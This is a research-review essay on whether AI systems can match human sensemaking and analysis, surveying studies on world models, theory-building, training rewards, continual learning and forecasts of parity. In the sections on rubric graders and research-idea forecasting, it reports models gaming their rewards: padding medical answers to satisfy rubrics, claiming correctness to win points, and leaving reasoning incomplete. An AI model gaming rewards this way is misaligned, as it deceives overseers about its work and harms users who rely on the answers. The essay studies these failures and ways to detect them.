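A model can generalise worse than people and still outperform them on unfamiliar problems. If the model's score falls from 99% on familiar problems to 85% on unfamiliar ones, and people's falls from 80% to 75%, the model drops 9 points more than people do but is still ahead. If the model instead falls from 90% to 60% and people fall from 80% to 70%, the model drops 20 points more and people are ahead.

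### Models of the world before language

Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that thinking starts with a model of the world. Such a model is an internal representation of how a situation works, which lets a person or animal imagine the results of an action before taking it. Mice and infants have these models without any language, and children later use language to combine and extend them. Developers of language models instead start by training a system to predict text, and hope it acquires a model of the world in the process.

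He therefore expects language models to be uneven, and to generalise weakly and unpredictably to situations unlike their training data. In December 2025, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, one of the hardest maths contests for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

Some of Tenenbaum's evidence comes from stacks of blocks. People can judge by looking whether a stack will fall. A program that simulates the next few moments with rough physics predicts their judgments accurately, without having been trained on stacks. In a January 2025 study that he cites, language models that can read images named the blocks' colours correctly but struggled to match people's judgments of stability. His own group used a language model only to translate verbal descriptions of blocks into code for the simulation. This combination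 predicted people's answers almost as well as the simulation had from pictures.

The group's newer prototype has a language model write a small probabilistic program for each problem, with only the variables that seem relevant. One kind of problem concerns canoe races. Suppose that Sam is as likely to be strong as weak, and that Sam and Kay lose a race. If they would lose 30% of races with a strong Sam and 70% with a weak one, the chance that Sam is strong falls to 30%. Then someone mentions that Kay barely slept. With an exhausted partner, even a strong Sam might lose 80% of the time, and a weak one 95%:

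Pr(Sam strong | lost, Kay exhausted) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The defeat is now only weak evidence about Sam. To reach this answer, the program has to add a variable for sleep that nobody had thought of, much as the officer had to add a column for ingredients. On problems with surprises like this, the prototype answered more like people than a language model alone did.

As with the "wudsy" task, a model can resemble people without being right. Researchers could assess the prediction more easily by giving people and models cases with known answers, adding an unexpected factor halfway through and comparing the extra drop in accuracy.

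Tenenbaum's remedy also includes a language model, so he isn't arguing that machines can't do these tasks. Today's agents already write and run code, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with a general inability to model unfamiliar situations. Tenenbaum could fairly reply that these systems no longer learn from language alone, since reinforcement learning also rewards them for what they achieve. In that case, his argument might be correct about learning from language alone without predicting a lasting gap between people and the best systems.

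### Believing more than the evidence supports

The management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, think that people differ from language models in how they treat evidence. A careful forecaster believes things only as strongly as the data justify. Felin and Holweg argue that discoveries need people who form a causal theory that the data don't yet support, and then use it to decide which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg call this gap between belief and evidence a "data-belief asymmetry".

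Their main example is powered flight. By 1900 people had been trying and failing to build flying machines for centuries. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought the idea hopeless. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in an attempt in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The *New York Times* had just estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wrights nevertheless broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, which gave them specific things to test.

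Felin and Holweg say a language model can't do this because it reflects what people have already written. They imagine a model trained in 1633 on every text published by then. Most of those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would call Galileo deluded.

The flight example doesn't require anyone to believe more than the evidence supports. An inventor could give powered flight a 5% chance and still try it if success would be worth 100 times the cost of the attempt, because the expected return would be five times the cost. In Bayesian terms, LeConte's mistake was to treat the observation that heavy birds can't fly as nearly decisive. Its likelihood ratio was close to 1, because heavy birds would be unable to fly whether or not an engine could lift a person.

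Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose a case in which the unpopular belief was right. Many equally bold theories have been wrong. They add that their 1633 model couldn't have distinguished Galileo's astronomy from the astrology of Tycho Brahe, another eminent astronomer. But many educated people of the time couldn't have either, so the thought experiment compares a model with Galileo rather than with astronomers in general.

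Felin and Holweg's account of how models work is also too narrow for current systems. A model that has only learned to predict text may well favour common claims over true ones, but reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer however rare it is. Agents can also produce new data by running experiments, as they did in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Felin and Holweg concede in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the reasoning they consider unique to people.

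*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Scores of scientists competed with language models to build theories about when people discuss racial and gender inequality. Individual models matched or beat the average scientist on several parts of the work, and the models' theories predicted the data better on two of the four tasks. This is strong evidence against the claim that models can only restate old theories, though matching the average scientist is a lower standard than matching the Wright brothers.

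The models also abandoned their theories more quickly when they saw new data. The study describes this as an advantage, because it may keep them from clinging to a bad theory, but notes that they may simply have generated a fresh answer from the new prompt. Felin and Holweg could see this as a weakness, since the Wrights had to keep going when others failed. The agent that rejected six approaches to its research question within fourteen hours gives some support to that view.

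So the most plausible version of their prediction is that models will propose good theories but give up on them too early. Researchers could test this by giving people and agents a mixture of right and wrong theories and arranging for the first experiment on each to fail. Experiments on the right theories would fail for a mundane reason, such as a faulty instrument. An agent that always persisted would do no better than one that always gave up, because doing well would require judging which theories to keep and which to drop.

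Language models can use old texts to predict new findings, which counts against the related claim that they can only describe what is already known. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), a system proposed theories, and researchers compared the theories' predictions with 4,554 later papers. The theories predicted later results significantly better when the system first read relevant papers than when it relied on the model's memory, although reading made the process almost seven times as expensive. But most new findings extend existing theories, so this doesn't show that the system could have overturned one.

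### Repeating an old discovery

The 1633 thought experiment could become a real one, but a modern model can't take part because it already knows that Galileo was right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the problem. A small open model from OpenAI had to say which of two explanations was a real reinterpretation of the evidence. Sometimes it saw the usual names, and sometimes the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics. It would get 50% by guessing:

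| Choice | With names | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativistic mass or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two episodes the researchers made up | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 attempts | 87% | 48% |

The researchers conclude that the model seemed to be recalling the answers rather than judging the theories. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because the names also helped with the two made-up episodes. Perhaps meaningful names let the model use its background knowledge, which a person would need too. Five episodes and one small model aren't enough to decide.

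Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work either, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Several groups have therefore trained "vintage" models from scratch on old texts. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English books, newspapers, journals and patents published before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer Alan Turing described in 1936. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly proposed testing whether a model whose knowledge ends in 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

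In an early result, a vintage model called talkie went slightly beyond its sources. Its training data contained almost nothing about digital computers, but after seeing examples it could write a few very simple programs in Python, a modern programming language. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. All of its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than a similar model trained on the web.

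A fair test of discovery is still some way off. Later facts leak into the training data through mislabelled documents and modern introductions to old books, and talkie has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checking for such leaks by testing a model on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and counting the ones after its cutoff that it has learned about. This check could detect leaked facts about a war more easily than a leaked idea in physics.

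Old text is also scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If it failed to invent the helicopter, we would learn little about Astra, which is far more capable. If it succeeded and no later knowledge had leaked into its training data, that would be strong evidence against Felin and Holweg's argument. A model trained only on text from up to 1633 would have even less to learn from.

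### Reorganising what people have written

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though the market understands none of it. In their view, a language model similarly condenses and rearranges what people have written, while it is people who observe the world, revise their beliefs and form new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do these things in principle, but don't expect larger versions of current models to do so.

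They predict that models will be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Models did better than generalist doctors on unusual cases in the studies of difficult diagnoses, which counts against the simplest version of this prediction. But a disease that is rare in clinics may still be common in the training data, because medical textbooks may cover it at length. A better test would use invented diseases with their own consistent biology, and give doctors and models the same notes on them.

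*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) makes the more specific prediction that AI in social science can't find a truly new mechanism, recognise when existing frameworks are inadequate or borrow a surprising idea from a distant field. These are claims about schemas, and judges could test them if they agreed beforehand on what would count as new. Otherwise a sceptic could dismiss any success as a recombination of old ideas. Most researchers never transform their subfield, so a model could fail this test and still match a typical professional.

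Ratings from working scientists partly fit the prediction. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models did worst in fields with competing interpretations and changing theories. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and preferred probable ideas to novel ones, so they might not recognise a good new framework if a model produced one.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, reply that a card catalogue couldn't do what language models do. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a text with nonsense, kept the word order, grammatical endings and numbers, and asked models to recover the meaning. In one passage, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair". The text was unpublished, so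 the model couldn't have looked this up and must have worked out the meaning from the structure of the passage.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated a scrambled post about American football on the day the post appeared. It correctly recovered the sport and a one-year contract worth $12 million, but it changed the Steelers to the Giants and seven years of "relative mediocrity" to seasons of "steady growth". The first error is understandable because nothing in the text identified the team. When OpenAI's o3 translated a shopper's question about eating Dutch bacon raw, it translated the bacon as the flavour enhancer MSG. After the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 translated the bacon as smoked beef.

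Retrieval alone can't explain these results, so comparing language models to a library leaves out something important. But the model recovered what is typical of such texts and replaced some of what was unusual, which is close to what Farrell and colleagues would expect. The same kind of error would be harmful in the outbreak, where the care-home cases were the unusual detail. These examples are only illustrations, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas have yet to publish their full results.

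They also argue that pattern matching is a large part of human thought, not an inferior substitute for it. Adults who can define an even number sometimes mistake 798 for an odd one, and people asked to pick out triangles often leave out those with three unequal sides. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people reason more rigorously than this with the help of tools such as notation, maps and diagrams. The officer's table is one such tool. If they are right, we can't tell which tasks a model will fail at from knowing that it matches patterns, particularly when it has similar tools.

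### Thinking and accountability in intelligence work

Some people in the intelligence profession grant that models can propose hypotheses and construct narratives, but deny that they think. They argue that human reasoning depends on intuition, emotion and a shared culture, which a machine can't experience as people do. We can't tell from this claim alone whether a model's analysis will be right. The claim could be tested if someone named a task that requires human intuition, such as judging whether a frightened witness is hiding something. Researchers could then compare models with experienced analysts on old cases where the truth later came out.

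Asking a language model won't settle the matter. It may reply that it only generates patterns and can't produce new knowledge, but it could have learned that answer in training, whether or not the answer is true.

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, published by The Cipher Brief in July 2026 and written by people who are building such a programme, argues for rebuilding intelligence analysis around AI. It proposes replacing the finished report with a continuously updated record of every judgment behind it, including how much the analyst trusted and weighted each source. It also proposes scoring the resulting forecasts against events, with measures such as the Brier score, and tracing each error to the judgment that caused it. AI would collect and label material and adapt the results to each reader.

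Yet even these enthusiasts leave judgment to people. They agree that models can produce reasoning, often fluently, but object that a model's explanation may not faithfully record how it reached its conclusion, so nobody can hold it to account. Researchers can test this objection, which makes it more useful than saying that models can't think. Suppose a model puts 68% on the salad leaves and gives the care-home cases as its main reason. Researchers can remove those cases and run the model again. If its confidence stays near 68% instead of falling back to the earlier 15%, the explanation was wrong.

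People might fail the same test. The Cipher Brief says that analysts have often formed judgments by reflex and recorded them poorly. It proposes saving each judgment as the analyst makes it. A scaffold can do the same for a model, as Murphy's forecasting system did with its belief state. Such records would make it possible to compare the accuracy of analysts and models over hundreds of judgments, but The Cipher Brief acknowledges that its approach doesn't yet have a long track record. An agency might still want a person to answer for its conclusions even if the model's judgments were more accurate.

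## What changes in training and tools could close the gap?

Developers face four practical obstacles, whatever language models may lack in principle. Good analyses are hard to score, so training can't easily reward them. Models often need more examples than people do to learn something new, and may not retain it. They may also have no suitable place to organise evidence while they work. And experts have left few records of how they reason. Researchers have proposed remedies for all four obstacles, but the evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

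### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can score reliably. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the model's answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. In a common version of the method, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. Nobody has to explain what was good about the right answers. But the model learns nothing from a question if all eight answers are right or all are wrong.

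Scores on checkable tasks can rise very quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Still, a model that could solve the problems without errors would have scored far above 5% in 2025. We can't tell from the scores how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning.

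### Graders with rubrics

A schema or a narrative has no answer key, so developers need a substitute. One is a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model checks. The usual formula is:

Reward = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. An answer key is the special case with a single criterion.

The best evidence for this method comes from research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for judging a plan for each goal. They trained a second model to write plans, which a copy of its untrained version graded. Only the grader could see the criteria, which made grading easier than planning. Machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours on the evaluation,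 preferred the trained model's plans to the untrained model's for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the criteria. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could judge only how sound they looked.

A model can also learn to score higher without improving its analysis. Suppose a rubric for the outbreak report has ten one-point criteria: four on the cause, three on the sources and three on what to do next. A long report that wrongly blames the chicken might miss only the criterion on explaining the care-home cases and score nine. A short report that correctly blames the salad leaves might meet every criterion on the cause and the sources but give no advice, and so score seven.

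| Report | One point per criterion | Points only for complete groups |
|---|---|---|
| Long, blames the chicken | 9 | 6 |
| Short, blames the leaves | 7 | 7 |

With one point per criterion, training would favour the wrong report.

Something similar happened when researchers trained a small model to give medical advice. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The doctors' criteria, which weren't used in training, measure whether the answer gets the important decision right. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

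Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help, so length alone wasn't the problem. The researchers had more success with a scoring system that gives points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them and makes no serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

Better graders also help only partly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak grader and a strong one, then had three leading models check the grades. In medicine, these models unanimously rejected 39% of the weak grader's newly awarded points early in training and 65% later on. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part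 criterion or only implied a required claim.

Even correct grading can reward the wrong things if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical test with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what a report should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

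These checkers were language models, whereas human experts judged the research plans. This difference may partly explain why the studies disagree. The training also differed. Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plans and gave a plan credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, including one against overlooked flaws. These rules may have made it harder to earn points by padding.

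Training with rubrics may work better for prose than for judgment. In the writing tasks in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two language models judging without seeing a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. But language models may prefer the style that such training produces.

Researchers have proposed further precautions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that graders can give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct, and requires the grader to quote the text that earns each point. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect the problem during training by scoring the same answers with a second, stronger grader. If the usual grader's scores rise while the stronger one's fall, the model is probably learning to exploit the usual grader's weaknesses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining rubrics with checkable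 answers worked better than using either alone.

### Rewards from resolved forecasts

Forecasts can also provide rewards once their outcomes are known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes how developers can use them to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. The model estimates the probability of an event from information available beforehand, and its reward depends on what happened. Developers can use past events so they don't have to wait for the outcome.

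Early results are good. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a combination of seven trained models had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions, significantly better than much larger models of the time. Those models worked from news articles the researchers supplied. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let a small model search for its own evidence during training, so the reward also influenced how it searched. They used more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Training made the model's stated probabilities 30–40% better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often events happened, and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

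The small trained model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on a variant of the Brier score, with 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). That difference is too small to mean much over 265 questions, but the small model cost only about 5% as much to run.

Rewards for forecasts are noisier than rewards for mathematics, because a worse estimate can score better on any single question. They also don't directly credit a good schema, though a model may build one because it leads to better forecasts.

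### Learning from a few examples

An officer may see only a few outbreaks like this one in her career, so she has to learn a lot from each. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, compared how people and models learn from the same few facts. They invented rankings of five famous Americans by skill at chess, such as Lincoln first, followed by Einstein, Kennedy, Presley and Roosevelt. Learners practised true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein". Then they judged every pair, including reversed statements ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln") and distant pairs such as Lincoln and Roosevelt.

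People took about ten repetitions to get 90% of the practice statements right, while fine-tuned models took 35. The models eventually learned these statements perfectly but did no better than chance on reversed versions of them. On the whole test they averaged 73–79%, depending on the ranking, compared with 86–90% for people. The human average excludes the quarter of participants who hadn't learned the practice statements well enough.

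Models learned much faster, in about two repetitions, when the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models on them. They also did better on the test than the fine-tuned models, though still worse than people. So people needed fewer examples than the fine-tuned models, but not fewer than the models that had the examples in the prompt.

The most successful people turned the separate statements into a ranking without being asked, and did about ten percentage points better than those who remembered the statements one by one. When Han and McClelland gave the finished ranking to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, it answered almost perfectly, so it could use the schema even though it hadn't built it. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and Astra has since devised its own notation for unfamiliar games, so newer models may need less help.

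A second experiment found a similar difference. In the number game, a player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which other numbers also fit. A person shown only 16 might think of even numbers, powers of two or numbers close to 16. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people's answers were close to those of a Bayesian model after one example, while a GPT model needed about four examples to come as close.

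### Retaining what was learned

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models improve with experience. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, and the tables get new names halfway through. The researchers compared each system's score with its score when it started every question afresh. The best system gained 25.4% of the possible improvement.

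That system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt. When the same model kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% both with its plain history and with Mem0, a program that stores and retrieves memories, but only 8.6% with a more expensive memory system. Astra also did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning than when it had to rely on notes. Keeping everything therefore works well until the history becomes too long for the model's working space. But a complete history doesn't stop agents from sticking to early mistakes, as they often did even after feedback showed that those were wrong.

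In the task most like the outbreak, systems had to draw conclusions across epidemiological studies with misleading correlations, and none learned much. Experts had agreed that the pattern was learnable, but the results compare systems only with each other, so people might have struggled too.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, did best. It cleared 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of tasks. These figures sound worse than they are, because a failure at one level also counts as a failure at every later one. If an agent passes 75% of the levels it reaches, it will on average finish:

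0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of tasks

A system with a steady 75% pass rate would also clear about 46% of all levels, roughly matching these results. We therefore can't tell from them how much the tested system learned, since it might have passed the later levels just as often without any memory of earlier ones. Feedback and a second attempt raised the share of levels cleared by a median of only 5.3 percentage points, and some of that gain may have come from the extra attempt alone.

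### External workspaces and explicit steps

Analysts often spread documents over a large surface, group related ones and mark important passages. Researchers at Virginia Tech study this practice under the name "Space to Think". *Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (2024) explains that the space serves as external memory and adds meaning, because clusters and distances show how documents relate. The researchers use a person's layout to guide a language model's summary. Virginia Tech reports in a short project description that such layouts can improve a model's performance, but gives no figures. Even a large improvement would mean only that a model can benefit from a schema a person has made, as Llama did from the ranking.

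*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (Guan and Rieh, 2026) proposes a workspace for people and agents to share. It would keep rival hypotheses separate, with the evidence for each, until the team decided between them. That could stop the team from neglecting the other hypotheses once it had an early favourite, but nobody has tested the design.

In *Structure Liberates*, Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow explicit sensemaking steps. Their system, SciSense, turns Pirolli and Card's account of sensemaking into eight stages, including foraging, schema, hypothesis and presentation. A large model wrote 120,000 accounts of how a researcher might get from a set of earlier papers to a new project. For half of them, the model was given the paper that actually followed and reconstructed a path to it. For the rest, it proposed its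 own direction. Smaller models then learned to write such accounts from the earlier papers alone.

Models trained on the reconstructions wrote plans that scored 2.0% higher for quality than those trained on open-ended proposals, and their plans were also more varied. Mooney and colleagues suggest this is because real papers vary widely, while one model's proposals tend to resemble each other. The plans also helped a coding agent produce better research than it did with no plan or with a simple planning prompt. But that test covered only five sets of papers, and a language model scored the results. The researchers also didn't train a model on the large model's plans without the eight stages, so the benefit may have come from imitating a stronger model rather than from the stages.

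Other evidence on explicit steps is mixed. GPT-4 proposed fewer hypotheses when researchers made it work through prescribed steps, while Murphy's system forecast better with its belief state than without it. Structure may help most when the model can keep revising it, as Murphy's system revised its belief state after every search.

### Records of how experts reason

Most published work gives the finished explanation but leaves out how its author reached it. The officer's report would include the table with the salad column, but probably not the table she abandoned or why she abandoned it. Training on such reports gives a model many examples of good schemas but few of someone abandoning a bad one. In SciSense, a model invented the reconstructions from the published result, so they don't supply the missing examples.

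Researchers have started to record how experts write and reason. Mooney and colleagues mention collections of scholars' keystrokes from writing papers and lawyers' step-by-step reasoning on case studies. But recording is slow, and an expert's record can contain mistakes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that detailed, correct reasoning is hard to obtain for forecasting because people also find forecasting difficult. It instead uses reinforcement learning, which lets the model find its own reasoning.

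A few examples may still help such training get started. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two research ideas would work better. With reinforcement learning alone, the model exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers had to fine-tune it first on a small set of reasoning examples. They intended the examples to teach a style of scientific argument, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn an expert's judgment from them. The running record of judgments that The Cipher Brief proposes for intelligence agencies could provide better material, particularly if it included the explanations that analysts rejected.

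### Which remedies have the best support?

The obstacles are ranked here from the best-supported remedy to the worst:

| Obstacle | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an analysis | Answer keys, resolved forecasts and rubrics | Strong for answer keys, good for forecasts and mixed for rubrics |
| Organising evidence | Workspaces and explicit steps | Gains in forecasting and in small tests of research planning, but worse results in one experiment |
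| Learning and retaining | Examples and full history in the prompt | Good within a task, but little evidence of lasting learning |
| Scarce expert records | Recording experts at work | Almost no tests of whether the records improve analysis |

The order of the middle two is debatable, because there is better evidence for keeping the full history than for any workspace, but keeping the full history doesn't solve the problem of lasting learning.

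The best-supported remedies mostly help a model answer questions that someone else has framed. Choosing a schema and noticing when to abandon it depend more on the remedies lower in the table. Researchers could test the last remedy in the table by training two copies of a model, one on finished reports and the other on the same reports plus the schemas the analysts discarded. They would then give both copies new cases in which the obvious schema is wrong, and have experts judge the results without knowing which copy produced them.

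## How long might parity take?

It may take years to find out which of these remedies work, so nobody can date parity precisely. Parity is easiest to date in forecasting, because tournaments had produced several seasons of scores by the time the best bots nearly matched professionals in summer 2026. The evidence on schemas and narratives comes from separate experiments with different tasks and comparison groups, so it doesn't show a trend to extrapolate.

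Estimates for those steps therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. Some people ask experts when they expect a much broader event, such as AI that can do every job. Others measure how quickly models improve at another kind of work, mostly programming, and assume the improvement will continue. The resulting dates range from 2027 to 2116, largely because people were predicting different things.

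### What the predictions are about

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of a smaller panel of experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), held in April and May 2026. The institute counts a commercial system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

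The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI hopes to have a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a period in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating rate.

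| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Institute's experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
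| Institute's experts, 2026 | A model completes 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |

The dates in the top two rows are 69 years apart, but they should be similar. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better could also do every occupation better. The gap suggests that the wording of the question influenced the researchers' answers at least as much as their views about technology did, so neither date deserves much weight.

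The panel's date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance is therefore 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60% (0.8 × 0.75) by 2065, and it reaches 50% somewhere around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions.

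Parity in sensemaking could come well before AGI as the institute defines it. A model might match the best public-health officers and still fall short of good architects or tax lawyers. AGI could also come first, though that is less likely. A system can meet the definition while failing at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and for an officer those tasks might include noticing that her table has the wrong columns.

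OpenAI's automated researcher would have to propose and test hypotheses, so it is more relevant to this question. But unlike the officer's work, much of AI research comes with a score for each attempt.

### METR's time horizon

The forecasts about eight-hour software tasks use a measure from METR, the organisation that also examined Anthropic's research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. METR times or estimates how long people need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified notation, the curve is:

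P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model should complete half of 12-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 99% of seven-minute tasks. A 12-hour task is one that takes a person 12 hours, though the model may finish it in a few minutes.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the 50% horizons of several leading models. The last column of this table follows from his rounded figures:

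| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes recent progress look more impressive, because from GPT-4 to o1 models were moving through the easy range, and their horizons have since doubled faster on harder tasks.

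### Extending the trend

In May 2026 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes, or 3.1 hours. If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the wait for a longer task is:

Months = (months per doubling) × log₂(task length / 3.1 hours)

A 40-hour task, about a week of work, is 3.7 doublings away. A 160-hour task, about a month of work, is 5.7 doublings away. The dates depend on which doubling time continues:

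| Doubling time | 40-hour tasks | 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | September 2027 |
| 4 months | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 7 months | Mid-2028 | September 2029 |

The 89 days come from METR (2026), which measured progress since 2024 on the set of tasks it introduced in January 2026. The middle rate comes from recent press accounts of METR's chart. Seven months is close to the doubling time over a longer period. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

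Changes to the measurements also change the projected dates. When METR updated its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% error in the starting point would shift the dates by only about six weeks.

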